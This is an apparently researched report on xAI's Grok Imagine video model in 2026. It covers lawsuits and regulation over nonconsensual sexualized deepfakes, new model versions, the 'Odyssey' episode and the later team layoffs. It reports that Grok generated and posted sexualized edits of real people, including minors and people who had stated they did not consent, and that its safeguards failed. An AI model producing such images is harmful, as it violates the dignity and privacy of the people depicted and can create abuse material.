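Eight days later, a woman using the name Jane Doe filed a class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), in federal court in San Jose on behalf of herself and others in a similar position. She argued that xAI knew about the danger and chose to profit from demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

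The San Jose case later had four plaintiffs, and KQED describes three of them, relying on xAI's account of their allegations. A plaintiff from Ohio posted a photo on January 1, and Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions within two days. A man from New Jersey found two altered versions of a shirtless photo. The third, a woman from South Carolina, learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges related to child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor; those images never appeared on X.

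Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over sexual images made from pictures of them. SFist reported that they blamed third-party apps powered by Grok. If so, the case could determine whether xAI is responsible for what other companies' customers make with its models. In August a woman from Wyoming joined the case, according to *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (Mullick, 2026). The newsletter Law4Startups reports that she alleges her stepfather turned a photo of her at age 11 into more than 7,000 explicit images.

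Another proposed class action alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training data and that this helps the model produce more of them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. This is technically possible, since training on generated images is common, but xAI has not disclosed enough about Grok Imagine's data for outsiders to check. The plaintiff might obtain the records if the case reaches discovery.

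In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued the company on June 3 for misuse of private information, again over fake sexualized images. English courts ask whether a person could reasonably expect the information to stay private, and then weigh privacy against freedom of expression. They have accepted that false information can be private, so the company cannot win just by showing that the pictures were fake.

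### Is Grok a defective product?

Several plaintiffs treat the images as a product safety problem. The Tennessee case, for example, includes claims of product liability and negligence. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Grok generates the picture, so xAI supplies more than a place to publish it.
2. The person in the picture suffers harm when Grok generates it, whether or not anyone posts it.
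3. The harm was foreseeable, since xAI had received warnings and advertised a setting for sexual content.
4. A safer design was available, because competitors' systems refused the same kind of request.
5. xAI is therefore responsible for the design, even if a user typed the prompt.

The second step matters most for images that were kept private. If the harm began only with publication, the woman from South Carolina would have no obvious claim over images that her father kept to himself. American law supports her position, since it already treats producing and possessing sexual images of children as serious crimes. The argument is weaker for an adult who never learns that a picture exists, because a court might accept that making it was wrong but ask what harm the person suffered.

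The fourth step is unusually well supported. Plaintiffs in product cases often need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and the competitors' refusals in the Reuters test support that claim. xAI could answer that strict filters also block legitimate uses, such as editing a swimwear advertisement, but that hardly explains why Grok altered photos after reporters told it the person did not consent.

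xAI's main reply is that users are responsible. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first such case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. That lawsuit does not answer the claims against the company, because a court can hold both a user and a manufacturer responsible for the same harm. It may even help the plaintiffs. To win, xAI has to argue that its own product generated illegal images, which is evidence that the safeguards failed.

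Another likely defense is Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It would be a strong defense if X had merely hosted photos uploaded by users. City of Baltimore tries to rule it out by arguing that Grok creates the images, because short prompts leave most of the details to the model. If someone asks Grok to put a woman in a bikini, the user supplies the photo and the idea, and Grok fills in what her body looks like. The outcome may therefore depend on how much a service has to add before it counts as a creator.

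The companies can also dispute where people may sue. KQED notes that X's terms have directed users to courts in northern Texas since November 2024. This could affect plaintiffs who posted their own photos on X. It should matter less for the woman from South Carolina, because nobody alleges that she uses X and she may never have agreed to the terms.

xAI lost one procedural dispute. On July 30 a federal judge in California allowed a group of women suing the company to remain anonymous, because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The decision does not show who will win, but it removes a strong reason for victims to drop out, since revealing their names would draw more attention to the images.

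### Which cases concern video

Most of the cases began with still pictures on X, and none of them appears to focus on version 1.0. Some are nevertheless broad enough to affect Grok Imagine:

| Case | What it concerns |
| --- | --- |
| Ofcom | Content on X, including Grok's images there |
| European Commission | X's handling of the risks from Grok |
| St. Clair | Sexualized images made from her photos |
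| San Jose class action | Mainly edits posted on X, but also private images |
| Tennessee teenagers | Images, reportedly made with third-party apps |
| Baltimore | Editing on X, the Grok app and Grok Imagine, including video |
| Virginia and Oregon | X, the Grok app and website, and the "spicy" setting |
| Asato | Fake sexualized images |

City of Baltimore addresses video most directly. The city describes how users can turn an uploaded or generated picture into a 6- to 15-second clip with sound, and cites The Verge's test in which Grok Imagine undressed Taylor Swift. Virginia's reference to a "spicy mode" also points to Grok Imagine.

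A court order to stop Grok from undressing people in photos would also remove one way of making videos of them undressed, since users could animate the altered photos. But an order limited to still images would not necessarily stop a user from uploading an ordinary photo and asking the video model to undress the person during the clip.

### Tests after the release

Reuters published its test of Grok's new restrictions in February. Ofcom ran its own in February and March, examining X, and Grok on X, from accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Using its own accounts lets Ofcom record what a user sees instead of relying on X's description. Ofcom has not published the results separately, but it can use them in its decision.

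On June 11, almost three months after xAI limited image and video generation to subscribers, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. The paywall had therefore not solved the problem, though hosting images is a separate failure from generating them. Better filters can stop new pictures, but xAI would have to find and delete existing ones separately.

These tests show that the safeguards remained unreliable, but not how often people got around them. Reuters chose difficult requests, and reporters search for deepfakes where they expect to find them. Measuring a trend would require repeating the same test on a random sample of requests, which only xAI can easily do.

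### New laws

Britain acted first, announcing on January 12 that a law against using AI to create nonconsensual intimate images would take effect that week. The law makes the person who creates an image liable even if nobody else sees it. The government also announced plans to ban apps designed to undress people in photos. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

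The US Take It Down Act was already law when the scandal began, but platforms' duty to remove images became enforceable only in May 2026. Platforms must take down a nonconsensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps someone whose picture is circulating on X but does little about pictures in a private app, because the person first has to know that they exist.

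In the spring, Canadian lawmakers amended a criminal justice bill to cover AI-generated images and people who are "nearly nude", which should include many of Grok's bikini pictures. They rejected a broader proposal to cover other sexualized or humiliating images, such as those showing a person with blood or bruises. Users had requested such images from Grok in January.

Japan's government relied on voluntary cooperation. It summoned X's local subsidiary on January 9 and raised the possibility of formal guidance under the country's AI law, which has no penalties. A week later, X had not responded.

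The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. The ban does fill a gap, because the Digital Services Act mainly regulates platforms, whereas the ban applies to the AI tools themselves. Regulators will still have to decide how it applies to a general-purpose generator like Grok, which can undress people but also makes cartoons and animates family photos.

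## What followed version 1.0, March to December 2026

Version 1.0 remained xAI's main video model for about four and a half months, until the company replaced it with version 1.5 in June. In November, xAI laid off most of the people who worked on Grok Imagine.

### The head of the team leaves

Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who headed the Imagine team, left xAI in early March, about a month after the release. Another co-founder, Zihang Dai, left around the same time, while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing the company. After these departures, Ross Nordeen was the only co-founder still working with Musk, and he left later in March.

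Zhang's departure seems to have had more to do with turmoil across xAI than with the video model, which still ranked first in image-to-video on Arena on March 6. By February, about half of the co-founders had left, and xAI had laid off some employees and reorganized the rest into four teams. In April, Michael Nicolls, who had worked on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, became xAI's president.

The Grok Imagine team nevertheless lost a lot of experience within a few months. Zeeshan Patel, the video team's first hire, had left by January, and Ethan He, who helped build version 0.9, had left by June. New engineers can read the code but may have to rediscover which mistakes to look for.

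### OpenAI ends Sora

In the week of March 23, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. According to The Decoder, the company cited resource constraints, and another reason was "likely a missing business model".

The two reasons are connected. A chip generating a video can't run a chatbot or train a new model at the same time, so a video service has to earn enough to justify the chips it uses. Sora 2 Pro was slow and expensive. At its API price of $30 a minute, someone who made ten 10-second clips a day would use $50 worth of video daily, or $1,500 a month. OpenAI's own costs were presumably much lower than its list price, but an ordinary subscription would still not have covered much heavy use.

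Musk saw OpenAI's decision to drop Sora as an opportunity. "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic," he wrote on March 25, adding, "We are doubling down." He also shared several videos made with Grok that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026).

xAI was promising a better model, but only six days earlier it had ended free access to Grok Imagine, probably because it too was short of computing power.

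The end of Sora removed a strong competitor, since Arena's voters had liked Sora 2 Pro about as much as version 1.0, but Sora's users could switch to Veo, Kling or Seedance as easily as to Grok. By early April, Seedance 2.0 was ahead of Grok in image-to-video on Arena, so xAI needed the better model that Musk had promised.

### The preview of version 1.5

On June 3, ten weeks after Musk's post, xAI gave developers a preview of version 1.5, which it described as an image-to-video model. The user had to supply the first frame, and the prompt described the camera movement, pacing and sound. xAI promised in *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026) that the clip would keep the picture's detail and lighting and continue it "rather than reinterpreting it".

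Someone who had only an idea could still use the model by generating an image with an image model and then animating it. This takes more work than typing a single prompt, but an image takes much less computation than a video, so a user can reject ten bad compositions before generating any video.

xAI also suggested using the model for longer scenes. A creator would prepare the first frame of every shot, animate each one and join the results. Because each shot starts from a new picture, mistakes at the end of one clip do not carry over into the next, as they do when a creator starts from the last frame. The creator instead has to make sure that the pictures match.

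The preview kept the length and resolution limits that version 1.0's API had for new clips. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, a listing by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which offers the model to developers, gives a length of 1 to 15 seconds and a resolution of 480p or 720p. Cloudflare also says the preview can edit and extend videos and generate them from text. xAI's announcement mentions only animating a picture, so Cloudflare may have been describing the whole interface rather than what the preview could do.

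### Better sound and shorter waits

Version 1.5 came out of preview on June 16. xAI released the standard model through its API and a quicker one, Video 1.5 Fast, on Grok's website and in its mobile apps. xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) lists three areas of improvement:

- Sound. Effects coincide better with what happens on the screen, and speech is clearer and matches the lips better.
- Motion. Objects warp less during a clip, and their weight and momentum are more believable.
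- Speed. The Fast model makes a six-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the previous model.

Sound was the most useful area to improve. When Artificial Analysis ranked video models in June, Grok was fourth without sound but eleventh with it. The claims about motion address another weakness, since early users of version 1.0 had complained that clips degraded toward the end and objects interacted badly. But xAI gave no measurements for sound or motion, so its announcement doesn't show how much either had improved.

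xAI wrote that the Fast model "almost doubles generation speed". At 25 seconds per clip, down from "40+", it would be 1.6 times as fast if the old time was exactly 40 seconds and twice as fast if it was 50. A user who makes one clip after another could produce 144 in an hour, compared with at most 90 before.

xAI gave this time only for the Fast model, so developers who used the standard version may have waited longer. The company did not explain how it made the model faster. If Grok Imagine uses diffusion, xAI may have trained it to take fewer denoising steps, but better software or more chips per request could also explain the difference.

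The apps also gained features for people who make many clips. Users could organize their work into projects and search everything they had made. They could also run several prompts at once, which developers had been able to do through the API since January.

Version 1.5 reportedly scored 1,473 in image-to-video, ahead of Seedance 2.0. xAI did not cite this score when it released the model, although it had used arena results to promote version 1.0. On Arena, version 1.0 had 1,404 points in March. If both scores come from that leaderboard, version 1.5 was 69 points ahead and would win about 60% of votes against version 1.0. That lead would be far larger than the few points that separated version 1.0 from Veo 3.1 at launch.

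### Voices, references and 1080p

On July 31, xAI extended version 1.5 to make videos from a prompt alone. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) also introduced native 1080p, meaning that the model generates video at this resolution instead of enlarging a smaller video. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so a clip takes much more computation.

Users could now also supply a voice recording, which helps with the changing voices that creators had noticed when they joined clips. The model receives the recording together with a picture of the character's face, so the character can sound like the same person from one clip to the next, even in a different setting.

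Version 1.5 also accepted reference pictures, as Grok Imagine had before. In xAI's examples, one picture shows a man and another shows a podcast studio, and the user can change either while keeping the other.

xAI listed 1080p for clips made from a prompt or a starting picture but not for clips made with references. Its sample code for references asks for 720p. A filmmaker may therefore have had to choose between a sharper picture and a more consistent character.

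| | Version 1.0, February | Version 1.5, June | Version 1.5, July 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Text or picture | Picture | Text or picture |
| Highest resolution | 720p | 720p | 1080p |
| Voice references | No | No | Yes |

Voice references also make impersonation easier, because the function that keeps a fictional character consistent could make a real person appear to say something, using just a photo and a recording. US app users on the SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Plus plans got the function first, and xAI promised it to all tiers within days. Developers had to ask for access. xAI did not explain why it treated the two groups differently. It may have wanted to know who was using voice references in large numbers, or may not have been ready to offer them to everyone.

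The next day, xAI changed the examples in its developer documentation from the earlier model to version 1.5, according to *xAI Docs* (2026) by Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks such changes. New developers who followed the documentation would now use version 1.5 by default. Version 1.0 had been the standard choice for about six months.

### Musk promises an "Odyssey"

Christopher Nolan's film of *The Odyssey* came out in July and has earned almost $1.8 billion. Musk had attacked it several times before its release, particularly because Nolan had cast Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, as Helen of Troy. According to Gizmodo, Musk first considered paying for a version by Mel Gibson and, ten minutes later, decided to let Grok make one.

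Musk promised a full-length film by the end of the year that would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer" (GamesRadar+, *Christopher Nolan can rest easy*). X then offered three cash prizes of up to $100,000 for prompts that showed what Grok Imagine could do with video and voices.

A similar idea had appeared in June, when xAI released version 1.5 and showed how David Thompson, a creator, had made an "Odyssey" trailer using only that model. A trailer suits a generator of short clips because it can keep jumping to new settings, as the android film from the February launch did. A full-length film is harder because the same characters have to talk, react and move through the same room for several minutes.

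On October 23, the Grok Imagine account on X posted the first result, a seven-minute video it called "Episode 1 of our Odyssey series." The account did not say how many episodes would follow. A two-hour film would need 17 or 18 episodes of that length in total, and ten weeks were left in the year.

The episode shows Odysseus's voyage to Troy and a battle. Homer's poem is about the journey home, so the series began before the main story. This fits poorly with Musk's promise to be true to Homer.

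### How the makers produced seven minutes

xAI made the episode with the director Dev Walker, who specializes in AI, and with Wonder Studios. Justin Hackney, a filmmaker, and Xavier Collins, an entrepreneur, founded the studio in 2025. It has raised more than $15 million, some of it from people who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*.

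Walker and the studio edited the episode from clips generated by Grok Imagine. Loupia (2026) reports in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* that these clips were 15 seconds long. Seven minutes would require at least 28 of them. The real number was probably higher, because films usually cut more often than every 15 seconds. If the average shot lasted five seconds, the makers needed 84 clips.

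The Grok Imagine account offered to publish a full breakdown of the work if viewers wanted one. Without that breakdown, we don't know how many attempts each shot took, whether the makers used voice and picture references, or how much they corrected by hand.

The price of generating clips probably didn't keep the episode short. At version 1.0's API price of $4.20 a minute, with one usable clip in 20 attempts, seven minutes of film would cost about $590 and a two-hour film about $10,000. Version 1.5 may cost more, especially at 1080p, but even five times as much would be only half of X's largest prize.

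Choosing the clips takes longer but is also manageable. A two-hour film made of five-second shots has 1,440 shots. At 20 attempts per shot and one minute per attempt, one person would need 480 hours, or 12 working weeks, to write the prompts and check the results. Several people could share the work. This estimate leaves out the script, the editing and the scenes the makers would discard, which were the parts critics complained about most.

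### What critics thought

TechCrunch's reviewer judged the pictures separately from the film as a whole. The reviewer found the episode more impressive than other videos Musk had recently posted and thought some moments could pass for real actors on a real sea, according to bdnews24.com's *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026).

The reviewer was much harsher about everything else. The narrator's backstory seemed endless, and one bearded face after another shouted stiff lines. The reviewer found no momentum in the episode and no reason to care about the characters. Less than halfway through, the reviewer was checking how much time was left, as the Chinese news site Ifeng recounts in *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026).

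GamesRadar+ also criticized the stilted delivery and found the battle dull. Users on X complained about plastic-looking characters, and some asked why people in a "historically accurate" film were speaking English. Others considered the film a good step forward for AI video despite its faults.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one viewer's complaint that the hard cuts, where one shot replaces another without a transition, made it obvious where a new prompt began. Hard cuts are normal in films and viewers rarely notice them, but they become distracting if the light, a face or the way someone moves changes slightly at the same moment. The model evidently made individual shots that looked good, but the makers failed to hide the joins between them.

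Some of the hostility had little to do with the model. Gizmodo had argued in July, before any footage existed, that Musk's involvement would not make any film better, and reviewers were comparing a seven-minute video with one of the year's most successful films. The criticism of the story and dialogue does not depend on that comparison, but not all of it applies to Grok Imagine, since people chose the script and the order of the shots. A better video model could fix the plastic faces and inconsistent cuts, but it would not by itself shorten the narration.

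### The layoffs of November

Three weeks after the episode, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that xAI had laid off most of the Grok Imagine team, about 60 people.

A few employees stayed to keep the product running, and users could still make pictures and videos. TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* cites people familiar with the decision as saying that xAI was moving resources to AI coding tools and Grok Bot, an AI agent. Jiemian's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026) adds that the product's future is uncertain without a dedicated team. Both outlets were relaying an earlier report, so neither independently confirms it.

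The explanation fits what the company had been doing since spring. In April, SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. It exercised the option on June 16, the same day version 1.5 came out of preview, and completed the purchase in August. After paying that much for a coding company, SpaceX had a strong reason to give it the engineers and chips it needed.

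SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk warned engineers that they could be fired for "wasting GPUs" and that renting out the chips might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

Video generation does poorly in such a comparison. In March, 1.9 million people subscribed to one of the SuperGrok plans. If all of them had paid $30 a month, they would have brought in $57 million a month, which also had to pay for the chatbot. Anthropic and Google were paying billions. Sixty salaries are a small saving at this scale, and the computing power the team would have used to train its next model was probably worth more to the company.

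This resembles OpenAI's decision in March to end Sora, which Musk had treated as an opening for xAI. Eight months later, his own company also decided that it had better uses for its resources, though it kept its product available.

A small team can probably keep the existing model running for some time, and a few engineers built version 0.9 in three months. Improving the model is harder because the remaining employees also have to keep the service online.

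They also have to maintain its safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that paying users could still use the "spicy" setting in late October. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, less than a month after the layoffs. If regulators demand better filters, xAI will need people who know how the system works.

### The leaderboards by December

Version 1.0 had probably fallen well down the rankings by December 2026. On Arena's text-to-video leaderboard, it slipped from fourth place in late January to eighth in mid-May. At that rate, it would now be around sixteenth, though this is only a rough extrapolation.

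Version 1.0's videos are about as good today as they were in February, but better ones are now available elsewhere. The difference in quality may be smaller than it looks from the rank, since a dozen other models could fit between version 1.0 and a leader 70 points ahead.

Version 1.5 is in a better position, but its reported lead over Seedance 2.0 is also weak evidence of how it ranked in December. ByteDance has since moved on to Seedance 2.5, which The Information lists as a topic of its article on the layoffs. As of late October, Grok Imagine had not been updated since July.

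Since February, Sora 2 Pro has left the market and Seedance has become one of Grok Imagine's main competitors. Runway and Google's Veo remain popular alternatives. Grok Imagine is still available, but xAI has given up most of the team it would need to keep pace with these rivals.
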